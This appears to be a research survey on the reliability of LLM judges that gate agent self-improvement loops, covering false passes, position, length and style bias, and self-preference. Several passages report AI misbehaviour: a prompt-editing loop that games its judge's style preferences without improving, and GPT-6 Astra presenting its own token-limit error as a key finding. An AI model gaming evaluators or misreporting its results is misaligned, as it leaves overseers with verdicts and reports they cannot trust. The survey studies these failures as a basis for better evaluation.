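A gate accepts or rejects each edit once, when the edit arrives. Some agents also review their past edits and remove those that don't work, which could correct the gate's mistakes, but this review is very sensitive to one kind of error.

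In *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 writes its own library of skills for hard programming tasks, with its weights frozen. It adds a skill when several of its failures share a pattern. Each skill's score is its successes minus its failures, divided by its total attempts. The system retires a skill that scores −0.10 or lower after at least 100 attempts, which means a success rate of 45% or less.

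Over 100 rounds, the share of held-out tasks the agent solved rose from 26% to 58%, averaged over the last ten rounds. Without skills, the share didn't change. The system wrote about 152 skills and retired 89 of them. When Zhang and colleagues let it retire skills after only 20 attempts, with a stricter threshold of zero, the gain disappeared because the system retired useful skills that had unlucky early results.

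They also prove that retirement, together with a cap of 50 active skills, sets a lower bound on the agent's expected performance. With their settings, the bound is 35 percentage points below the performance without skills, which was 26% on these tasks, so here the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes an unbiased estimate of how much each skill adds, but the retirement rule uses only attempts that used the skill, so it would remove a skill that raised success from 26% to 40%.

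In Ratchet, unit tests decided which attempts had succeeded. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a fallible judge decides instead. They deliberately added errors to reliable verdicts, mainly in a report-writing task but also, as a check, on code. Retirement still worked when errors were equally common in both directions. It stopped working once false passes, where the judge accepts a failed attempt, became common enough, and collecting more data didn't help.

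Ratchet's rule shows how this can happen. If a skill succeeds with probability p and the judge passes a share f of the failures, the recorded success rate is

p + (1 − p)f

The rule retires a skill only if its recorded success rate is 45% or less. If a skill works 20% of the time, its recorded rate stays above 45% however many attempts the system collects once f, the share of failed attempts that the grader passes, exceeds 31%. For a skill that works 40% of the time, the limit is only 8%. This fits the finding in *The Blind Curator* that retirement kept working only with graders that had almost no false passes, such as unit tests.

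The judge with the higher overall accuracy can be the worse choice. Suppose a skill works 20% of the time. A judge that rejects 40% of successes and passes 40% of failures is right 60% of the time. It records a success rate of 44%, so the system eventually retires the skill. Another judge never rejects a success but passes 35% of failures. It is right 72% of the time, yet it records a success rate of 48%, and the system keeps the skill for good.

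The damage is hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the agent's output fell only where the false passes also stopped it from writing new skills, because it writes them in response to failures. Elsewhere, average quality held steady while the library filled with skills that should have been removed. The researchers recommend planting known defects in some outputs before deployment and counting how many the judge passes.

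False passes also do harm when a judge selects among finished attempts. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a program chose at random among the attempts that a judge had passed. Refining the judge's instructions cut the number of failed attempts it passed from 105 to 71. The chosen attempt succeeded 45.5% of the time when the judge had the best instructions and 33.9% of the time when it judged without them. The first draft of the instructions had lowered the success rate to 30.4%.

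All these judges assess one attempt at a time. A comparator that compares outputs made with and without a skill is less affected by general leniency, because leniency raises both sides equally. But it may detect no difference when both outputs fail, just as when both succeed. Wang and colleagues tested a published rule that retires any skill whose measured gain is close to zero. The rule is meant for skills the model no longer needs, but it also removed 57.5% of the skills in cases where the model failed both with and without the skill. Those skills needed repair, and removing them would hide that the agent still couldn't do the task.

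### How accurate comparators are now

Current comparators usually agree with people on everyday questions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a model's choices between chatbot answers with a native speaker's, using one speaker and about 100 pairs each for English, Korean and Chinese. When neither called a tie, the model and the speaker agreed on the more helpful answer in 88% to 93% of cases.

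A better test for a gate uses pairs that differ as little as parent and child and have a known right answer. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from descriptions of experiments in published machine-learning papers. A model added one flaw to each description, such as letting test data leak into training, which typically changed 2% of the text. The comparator had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs.

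The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in 86% to 88% of single comparisons, and right in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs. Their real accuracy may be somewhat higher, since the researchers had removed many pairs that models found easy and estimate that about 14% of the pairs are invalid. However, models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, more open about their procedure or more conventional, and voting would not remove these systematic errors.

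These two scores also show how much a stricter gate can help. The older Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single comparisons and in both orders for 43% of pairs, so it was wrong in both orders for about 11%. A gate that uses one comparison breaks even, accepting as many improvements as regressions, when 34% of edits are improvements. A gate that accepts a child only if it wins in both orders accepts 43% of improvements and 11% of regressions, so it breaks even when 20% of edits are improvements.

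Accuracy drops further when quality is a matter of expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models, including Opus 5, which did well on the tampered experiments, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

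With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. Seeing the proposals side by side hardly helped, since Fable 5 scored 58% when it rated each one separately. Liu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for pairwise judging when comparing programs.

The hardest pairs were proposals written for the same research question, which are the most like pairs in a self-improvement loop, where parent and child respond to the same task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, and that hiding the question raised their accuracy on these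 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but any comparator that reads the task along with the outputs could plausibly have the same fault.

Models seem to do better on other tests of research ideas. In *LigBench* (2026), a model's choices on 100 random pairs agreed with those of PhD-level researchers 71% of the time on overall rating and 79% on the size of the contribution. The proposals in TASTE all came from one model with similar instructions, so the differences between them may have been harder to see.

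The table gives the break-even point for each accuracy, assuming that the human choices are correct and that gains and losses are equal. As in Zheng and colleagues' study, nobody had optimized the candidates to win the comparison.

| Test | What the comparator chose between | Accuracy or agreement | Share of edits that must be improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | Chatbot answers, ties excluded | 88–93% | 7–12% |
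| Ebadian and colleagues, best models | Sound and flawed experiments, one order | 86–88% | 12–14% |
| *LigBench* | Research ideas | 71–79% | 21–29% |
| Baig and colleagues, best model | Safety research proposals | 60% | 40% |

Training on the right person's choices can help a model predict judgments of taste. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models, which score one idea at a time, on the preferences of two PhD researchers. Each model predicted the choices of the researcher it was trained on 77% to 80% of the time and the other researcher's about 75% of the time. Models trained on the preferences of language models predicted the same researchers' choices only 46% to 67% of the time. A loop that trains its comparator on another model's verdicts may therefore learn preferences that experts don't share.

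Agents seem to have particular trouble choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results, and the researchers compared these predictions with the actual outcomes. They found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked was better than the first one it had written down.

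## Position, length and style biases

A comparator may prefer a summary because it comes second in the prompt, is longer or sounds more certain. These preferences bias the result in the same direction every round, so extra comparisons don't cancel them out.

### How researchers measure position bias

Position bias is a preference for one place in the prompt. The standard test is to show the comparator each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. Reversing the order can't change which summary is better, so a comparator that picks a different summary the second time was wrong at least once. The test can detect this without anyone having labeled the better summary.

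Showing a comparator each pair in both orders gives two figures. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the preferred candidate changes with the order, and the slot bias is how far the share of first-slot choices is from 50%. If a comparator chooses the first slot both times for 20 of 100 pairs, and the second slot both times for another 20, its flip rate is 40% but its slot bias is zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1-mini. The first answer won most of the comparisons on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, but the order significantly affected the verdicts on 24 of the 29.

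In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most model judges favoured the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 15 judges on 22 tasks in *Judging the Judges*. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same answer in both orders 82% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude 3 Haiku. On a second benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku's figure was 23%. Random variation doesn't explain these reversals, because the stronger judges gave the same verdict about 95% of the time when they received an identical prompt again.

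Newer judges do better on chatbot answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, the slot bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Among the 16 judges whose flip rates they measured, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with correct answers. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were also extremely repeatable, so asking it the same question again would not have exposed the bias. Liu and colleagues used this model in many of their self-paired loops, where it judged each pair in only one order.

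Long documents produce much higher flip rates. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on creative writing averaging about 3,500 tokens and medical reviews averaging about 4,800.

| Comparator | Flip rate, creative writing | Flip rate, medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
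| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |

A model's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slot bias of only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of news summaries where the order affected this model's verdict. Haiku chose the second slot in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first slot in both orders for one.

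The layout of the prompt also affects which position a judge favours. When Zarei and colleagues placed the news article before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot both times for 52% of pairs and the second slot both times for 1%. When they placed the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

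### Why parents and children are hard cases

Shi and colleagues found that judges flip most often when the candidates are close in quality. This is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from how they measured quality. They calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each flipped pair as half a win for both sides, so a judge that flips on 60% of pairs can never produce a win rate more than 20 points from 50%, however different the answers are.

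Ebadian and colleagues' flawed experiment descriptions are better evidence, because each was nearly identical to the sound version. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on that test imply that it flipped on about 46% of pairs, although its slot bias on MT-Bench was 0.4 points. The best models flipped on about 17%, so flips should be common when a gate compares a parent with a lightly edited child, even if the comparator is strong.

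Zarei and colleagues suggest that a comparator falls back on position when it has to name a winner but detects little difference in quality. The pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more similar in wording than the others, though, so a builder can't predict from the text alone which verdicts will flip.

A useful test for position bias needs real pairs of outputs from parent and child agents, because submitting two copies of the same summary won't reveal it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every pair of identical plain texts a tie, and order effects appeared only when one of the two candidates had citation-like formatting.

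### Position bias inside a gate

Suppose the summarizer's comparator picks the second slot 65% of the time when two summaries are equally good, and the program always puts the child's summary second. If the agent proposes 30 edits that don't affect quality, a gate that uses one verdict per edit accepts about 20 of them. An unbiased comparator would accept 15.

Extra votes make this worse. If the gate takes the majority over three documents, each child has a 72% chance of passing, and 22 of the 30 are accepted. With nine documents, about 25 are.

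The usual remedy is to accept a child only if it wins in both orders. When the two summaries are equally good, the child wins with probability 0.65 from the second slot and 0.35 from the first. If the two verdicts are independent, it wins both with probability 0.65 × 0.35, or about 23%, so about 7 of the 30 edits are accepted. If the comparator chose between equal summaries purely by slot, no edit would win in both orders. But if it also had stable preferences for irrelevant features, such as length, up to 35% of the edits could win both, which is 10 or 11 of the 30.

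The rule for ties can undo all of these gains. Many systems treat a flipped verdict as a tie, and Liu and colleagues' gate accepts a child that wins at least as many verdicts as its parent. A gate that combined those two rules over three documents would accept about 20 of the 30 worthless edits, the same number as a gate that used a single verdict in one order. It would accept about 10 if it required the child to win more verdicts than the parent.

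Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls, unless the program skips the second call when the child has already lost the first. Testing the child in the less favoured slot first skips the most calls. In the example, only 35% of the worthless edits would then reach the second call.

The two-order rule also rejects more good edits. Suppose a real improvement wins 80% of the time from the second slot and 55% from the first. A single comparison with the child second accepts 80% of such improvements, while the two-order rule accepts 44%, so the loop needs nearly twice as many proposals to make the same progress. However, a larger share of the accepted edits are real improvements, because the acceptance rate for worthless edits falls by a larger factor, from 65% to 23%.

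Many decisions can be lost when a verdict that flips after the answers swap places is counted as a tie. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties under this rule, although Norman and colleagues had measured a slot bias of less than one point for the model.

Randomizing the order and running the comparator once takes less compute. This removes the advantage of the second slot and reduces the 20 accepted edits to 15, but the comparator's guesses still affect the decision. Xiang and colleagues' prompt optimizer randomizes the order over four rounds, which also averages out some of the guessing.

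### Length and style stay with the candidate

Swapping the order of two candidates helps detect position bias because a comparator that favors one slot can change its choice after the swap. It doesn't reveal a preference for longer text, since the comparator can choose the longer summary in both orders and appear consistent.

Zarei and colleagues measured this preference on summaries from four models. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, and winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. The researchers then set a target length for each summary of 10% of the article's length, and a word-counting program sent back any summary that missed it. The average difference shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%. Without human ratings, they couldn't tell how much of the original 74% was bias, because the extra words might have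 contained a useful fact.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn against generalizing from one set of instructions. The correlations are also smaller than the value of around 0.02 that chance alone would typically produce with about 2,400 pairs, so the way they combined the two orders may have hidden an effect. Either way, Zarei and colleagues' result is more relevant to the summarizer.

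In a loop, the effect of a small preference for length accumulates. Suppose 15 of the 30 worthless edits each make the summaries 13 words longer, the other 15 each make them 13 words shorter, and the longer summary wins 74% of the time. The gate accepts about 11 of the lengthening edits and 4 of the shortening ones. If each accepted edit builds on the last, the summaries end up about 94 words longer and no better.

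Requiring a win in both orders doesn't slow this growth in length. If the two verdicts are independent, the gate would accept about 8 lengthening edits and 1 shortening edit, which is still a difference of about 7. Such growth can be large, as answers from Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model more than doubled in length over two rounds.

Builders often report a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

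P(win) = σ(a + b × d)

where d measures how much longer the model's answer is than its rival's, b is the judge's preference for length, and a is whatever advantage remains. Setting d to zero gives the win rate the model would be expected to have with answers of equal length. If a = 0.2 and b × d = 0.8, the ordinary win rate is 73% and the length-controlled rate is 55%.

The length correction applies to an average over many questions, so it can't fix an individual decision at the gate. It is also applied after the loop has selected for length. If the longer answers contained more useful information, the correction may remove some of the credit they deserved. Because it adjusts only for length, the remaining advantage a still includes the judge's preferences for confident wording, headings or citations.

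These other preferences can be strong. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe a report of about 12,000 tokens on simulating an electric field around a catalyst. The user's main difficulty was the molecule's uncertain orientation, which the report addressed in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max, scoring the report by itself, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The report's broad coverage seems to have affected the model's score more than its failure to answer the question.

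A prompt-editing loop can find and exploit a judge's style preference without changing the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a loop that learned to begin every explanation with vocabulary its pointwise judge favored. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent became no better at identifying defects.

### Is comparing more stable than scoring?

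Liu and colleagues justify their gate partly by arguing that pairwise judgment is more stable than scoring. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite when they changed the style of an answer. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, sophisticated or agreeable, with instructions not to change the facts, and the judge evaluated the pair again.

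The rewrite reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the answers, but only 9% when it scored each one from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost identical effects. Position bias doesn't explain the gap, because the pairwise verdicts combined results from both answer orders. However, a reversal wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the rewrite might have made the answer clearer and MT-Bench has no fixed correct ranking.

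A second experiment dealt with this problem by using a program to check whether each answer followed three formatting instructions. When both answers followed all three and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a pairwise tie in only 2% to 7%. The researchers then made answers that broke one or two instructions more assertive. The judges' pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, while their scoring accuracy hardly changed. This is stronger evidence that comparison magnifies irrelevant differences, although the judges were older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

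Because scores rarely change, they have a drawback when used in a gate. Even the smallest flaw in this experiment, one broken instruction out of three, was probably larger than the effect of most single edits to a prompt. If parent and child nearly always receive the same score, a gate that requires a higher score will reject useful children along with worthless ones. That may be why pairwise judging did better than scoring when Liu and colleagues used both to evolve programs, though the choice of method made little difference in Baig and colleagues' test on research proposals.

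Order also affects judges that score answers instead of comparing them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of items in a scoring rubric affects the scores. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, replacing one fixed order with a balanced set of orders changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of prompts.

"More sensitive" therefore describes pairwise judging better than "more stable" does. A builder who can list what a good summary must contain may do better to score each summary against that list. Comparison is more useful for detecting differences too small to show up in a score, provided the summaries are similar in length and style.

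### Which corrections have measured effects

Most studies of order swapping measure whether the judge becomes more consistent. *LCES* (2025), which grades essays through pairwise comparisons, also measured agreement with human scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On TOEFL11 essays, correcting for position raised agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, which had changed its choice on 51% of pairs when the order was swapped. GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell from 0.664 to 0.658. Correcting for position seems to help mainly when the comparator is badly biased, and even then the gain in accuracy can be small.

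If the comparator reports probabilities, a builder can instead estimate its slot bias and remove it, which is a form of calibration. The comparator in the gate example favours the second slot by odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.86 to 1. When it gives a child in that slot a 60% chance of being better, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Dividing 1.5 by 1.86 gives 0.81, which corresponds to a 45% chance, so the gate should reject the child. *BayesJudge* estimates a separate position effect for each judge from swapped pairs, without human labels. But the bias varies with the task and the prompt layout, so the builder has to estimate it on pairs from the loop itself.

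*JudgeLM* (2023) addresses position bias during training by showing the judge each training pair in both orders with the same correct verdict, so that the judge learns to attend to the content. A judge that learned this well would need only one call per comparison.

Changing the form of the answer has had larger but less straightforward effects. Zarei and colleagues had judges write an analysis of the summaries on each criterion before comparing them, and also let them answer "equal". These two changes cut the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. Much of the new consistency came from ties, since the judges named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of pairs. A gate that required a clear win would reject most children under this procedure. When judges compared the summaries overall without writing the analysis, offering "equal" increased inconsistency in six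 of eight settings, because many judges called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce position bias either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judging without written reasoning reduced the most extreme differences between the two orders, although it sometimes increased the average difference. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' test on medical reviews, Qwen3-32B flipped on 37.8% of pairs with its reasoning mode on and 21.1% with it off.

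Wahi tested a simpler change on a pointwise judge of code quality, asking it to write its explanation before its score instead of after. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four rounds of rewriting the rubric had brought no improvement. But agreement had been 46.3% before those rewrites, so the net gain was only three of the benchmark's 54 code directories. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

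## Bias towards the judge's own outputs

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs, or those of its model family, above equally good ones from other sources. This differs from length bias, which can favor a long summary regardless of who wrote it. Self-preference is an obvious worry for self-paired loops, where the same model writes the candidates and picks the winner.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

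A model that picks its own summaries over another model's 70% of the time may be biased, or its summaries may really be better 70% of the time. Determining which is true requires an external measure of which summary is better, because the verdicts look the same in both cases, even with extra votes or the order swapped.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were hard mathematics problems, factual questions and short programs, all with known answers, and each model judged every pair in both orders. The informative pairs have exactly one correct answer. Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge picks its own correct answer over a wrong one, and harmful when it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

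Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and the answers they chose were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on such pairs in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. The 97% is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because a model that wrote the correct answer in 97 of 100 such pairs could reach the same figure by always choosing its own answer.

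Even the 86% doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that gets a problem wrong may find the same kind of mistake convincing in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own work should give a higher probability of winning the comparison to its own wrong answer than to the substitute.

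Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 total comparisons. The judges' willingness to accept other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some real self-preference remained. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, but this is based on only 20 wrong answers. Llama 3.1-70B showed no such difference on the same problems.

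When a gate rejects a correct answer, the remedy depends on the cause. Using a comparator from another model family can remove a bias towards the agent's own work. If the comparator can't detect the mistake in the other answer, the builder needs a more capable comparator or a known answer to give it.

### Recognition and familiarity

The best-known early explanation was that models favour text they recognize as their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models, including GPT-4, to rate news summaries and identify which ones they had written. All three identified their own summaries more than half the time before any fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at this task, their self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with their accuracy.

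Part of the evidence came from pointwise scores. In an example from a forum summary of the study, GPT-4 rated its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0. The researchers converted these scores to 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 for Claude 2, where 0.5 would mean equal treatment. It's impossible to tell from that number whether GPT-4's summary deserved the higher rating.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with pairwise comparisons, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% probability of being better, but it gave other models' inferior summaries about 67%. Compared against this baseline, GPT-4's apparent self-preference became a preference for other models' work. GPT-5's labels may be wrong too, but the result makes the explanation that models favor their own outputs because they recognize them look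 much weaker.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation, and it doesn't require a model to recognize anything. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. Text has low perplexity for a model when the model gives its tokens high probability on average. This tends to be true of what a model writes itself, so a general preference for familiar text will look like a preference for its own writing.

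### Judges and their relatives

If familiarity matters, a judge should also favour text from models that write like it. Developers often train one model on text another has generated, and the trained model, or student, picks up some of the other's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) found that judges favoured their own students, especially smaller ones. The bias is hard to detect, particularly on subjective questions. It can arise when the judge generated the student's training data, when the judge and the model that generated the data belong to the same family, or when one of those two descends from the other (Tech Times, *When AI Grades AI*, 2026).

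A builder may choose a comparator from a different model family to avoid this bias, but the bias can remain if the agent was trained on outputs from the comparator's family. For example, a builder might train a small Llama model on summaries written by a GPT model, then use a GPT model as the comparator.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the family effect without giving any judge its own answers. Judges from four open model families compared answers from all four, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. "Support" in the table is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting a split decision as half a win. The differences are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

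| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference | Naive estimate of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.7 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased towards their own families when bias is measured by comparing different judges on the same family's answers. The naive estimate instead compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three, which makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair. That gap mostly reflects which family writes better, because every judge rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

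On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adjusting for log-probability shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since text that is more predictable to a judge may also be better in ways the other controls missed.

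### Newer judges can lean either way

Awuni and colleagues tested models from 2024. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, the newest from late 2025, on answers to 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and a choice counted only if the model made the same choice with the order reversed.

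Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. More capable models weren't reliably less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first 74% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time. When these two judged pairs of equally good answers by other models, they picked a designated answer in both orders 43% and 42% of the time, respectively. A fair and perfectly consistent judge would do so 50% of the time.

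These figures mix self-preference with a judge's general preferences for style. Yang and colleagues argue that the comparison with other models' pairs removes these general preferences, but it doesn't seem to. Each answer in those pairs takes a turn as the designated one, so a preference for bullet points helps as many designated answers as it hurts and cancels out. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself. The figures also rely on two other language models to decide which answers are equally good.

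### What the bias does in a loop

In an ordinary self-paired gate, self-preference in the strict sense does nothing. Suppose the comparator adds a bonus b to the log-strength of every output that its own model wrote. The parent and child agents both run on that model, so under Bradley–Terry the child wins with probability

σ((s_child + b) − (s_parent + b)) = σ(s_child − s_parent)

The bonus cancels. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues' best results largely survived a change to comparators from other families.

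A preference for familiar wording can favor one summary over another even when the same model wrote both, because one can be more typical of the model than the other. Suppose the child's prompt asks for a table of figures before the text. The model would seldom write such a summary unprompted, and because the comparator never sees the prompt, the summary will be less familiar to it than the parent's.

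The bias in any one comparison is probably small. Awuni and colleagues estimate that an answer's log-odds of winning rise by 0.14 when it is one standard deviation more familiar than the other, which raises an even chance of winning to 54%. Their estimate counts split decisions as ties, so the effect on decisive verdicts may be larger. The bias is much weaker than the preference for longer summaries that Zarei and colleagues found, but it favors the more familiar answer in every round.

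Loops that train weights can turn this push into a loss of variety. Suppose a model writes three equally good, equally long summaries of a document with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the comparator's log-strength for a summary rises by g for each unit of its log-probability. Putting this preference into the formula behind DPO gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + g/β)

If g is half of β, the exponent is 1.5, and one round of training moves the probabilities to 58%, 27% and 15%. If the trained model serves as both reference and comparator, a second round moves them to 69%, 22% and 9%. Over the two rounds, the chance that two attempts produce different summaries falls from 62% to 46%. This is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, except that here the favoured summary is no better than the others. In later rounds, the comparator has fewer kinds of summary to choose from.

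The bias matters most when the agent's own work is compared with work from another source, because only the agent's work then receives the bonus b. The other work might be another model's draft, a human edit, or the output of a child agent that runs on a different model. In the last case, a comparator from the old model's family would tend to favor the old agent over the upgrade.

Awuni and colleagues put the family bonus at about 0.3 in log-odds. A comparator with that much bias against an outside edit would prefer it 53% of the time if a fair comparator would prefer it 60% of the time. Some judges would be far more biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders for 74% of equally good pairs, so a gate that required an outside edit to win in both orders could accept at most 26% of equally good outside edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would instead accept outside edits too easily.

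The work of current models still leaves room for human edits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from staff jobs at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If Epoch's staff improved an agent's drafts and the agent's model then chose between the versions, a bias towards its own work would tend to make the loop discard the improvements.

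In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the abilities of the models it was testing. A comparator that missed the same error could easily prefer the draft with the striking finding to a human's corrected version. To distinguish this mistake from self-preference, a researcher could show the comparator another model's report with the same flaw, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers.

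### What the remedies reduce

The usual advice is to take the comparator from another model family. By Awuni and colleagues' figures, this removes a bias of 3 to 8 percentage points. It doesn't fix errors that come from poor judgment, and the new comparator may be a worse judge. In the same study, Gemma reversed its choice on 79% of pairs when the order changed, and Qwen on 42%. Replacing a Qwen comparator with Gemma would therefore remove a bias of 7.6 points but give the agent a judge whose choices depend mostly on the order of the outputs.

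Choosing a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee independence either. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and often on each other's outputs, so judges from different families can assign high probability to the same phrasing and miss the same errors. According to Tech Times, most developers don't disclose their training sources, so a builder often can't check directly for preference leakage. Awuni and colleagues suggest recording the probability that the judge assigns to each candidate's text. If it is consistently much higher for one side, the judge's verdicts are suspect.

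A mixed panel reduces the bias. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, so a panel of all four gives them 56.3%, which cuts the advantage from 7.6 points to 1.9. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. But a balanced panel can still be inaccurate. Awuni and colleagues' panel matched the human verdict 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict.

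Shared errors also make a panel smaller than it looks. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges would be worth two if the correlation were about 0.44. Panels can also fail once a policy trains against them.

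Rewriting both candidates into a common style should keep the judge from recognizing its own output by its wording. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference, and that changing either can help reduce the bias. A builder using someone else's model can't change its post-training data. In a summarizing loop, though, the child's improvement may be clearer wording, which rewriting would erase. The rewriting model may also correct a mistake in one summary or add one to the other. The method suits tasks where only the content counts, such as choosing between two solutions to a problem.

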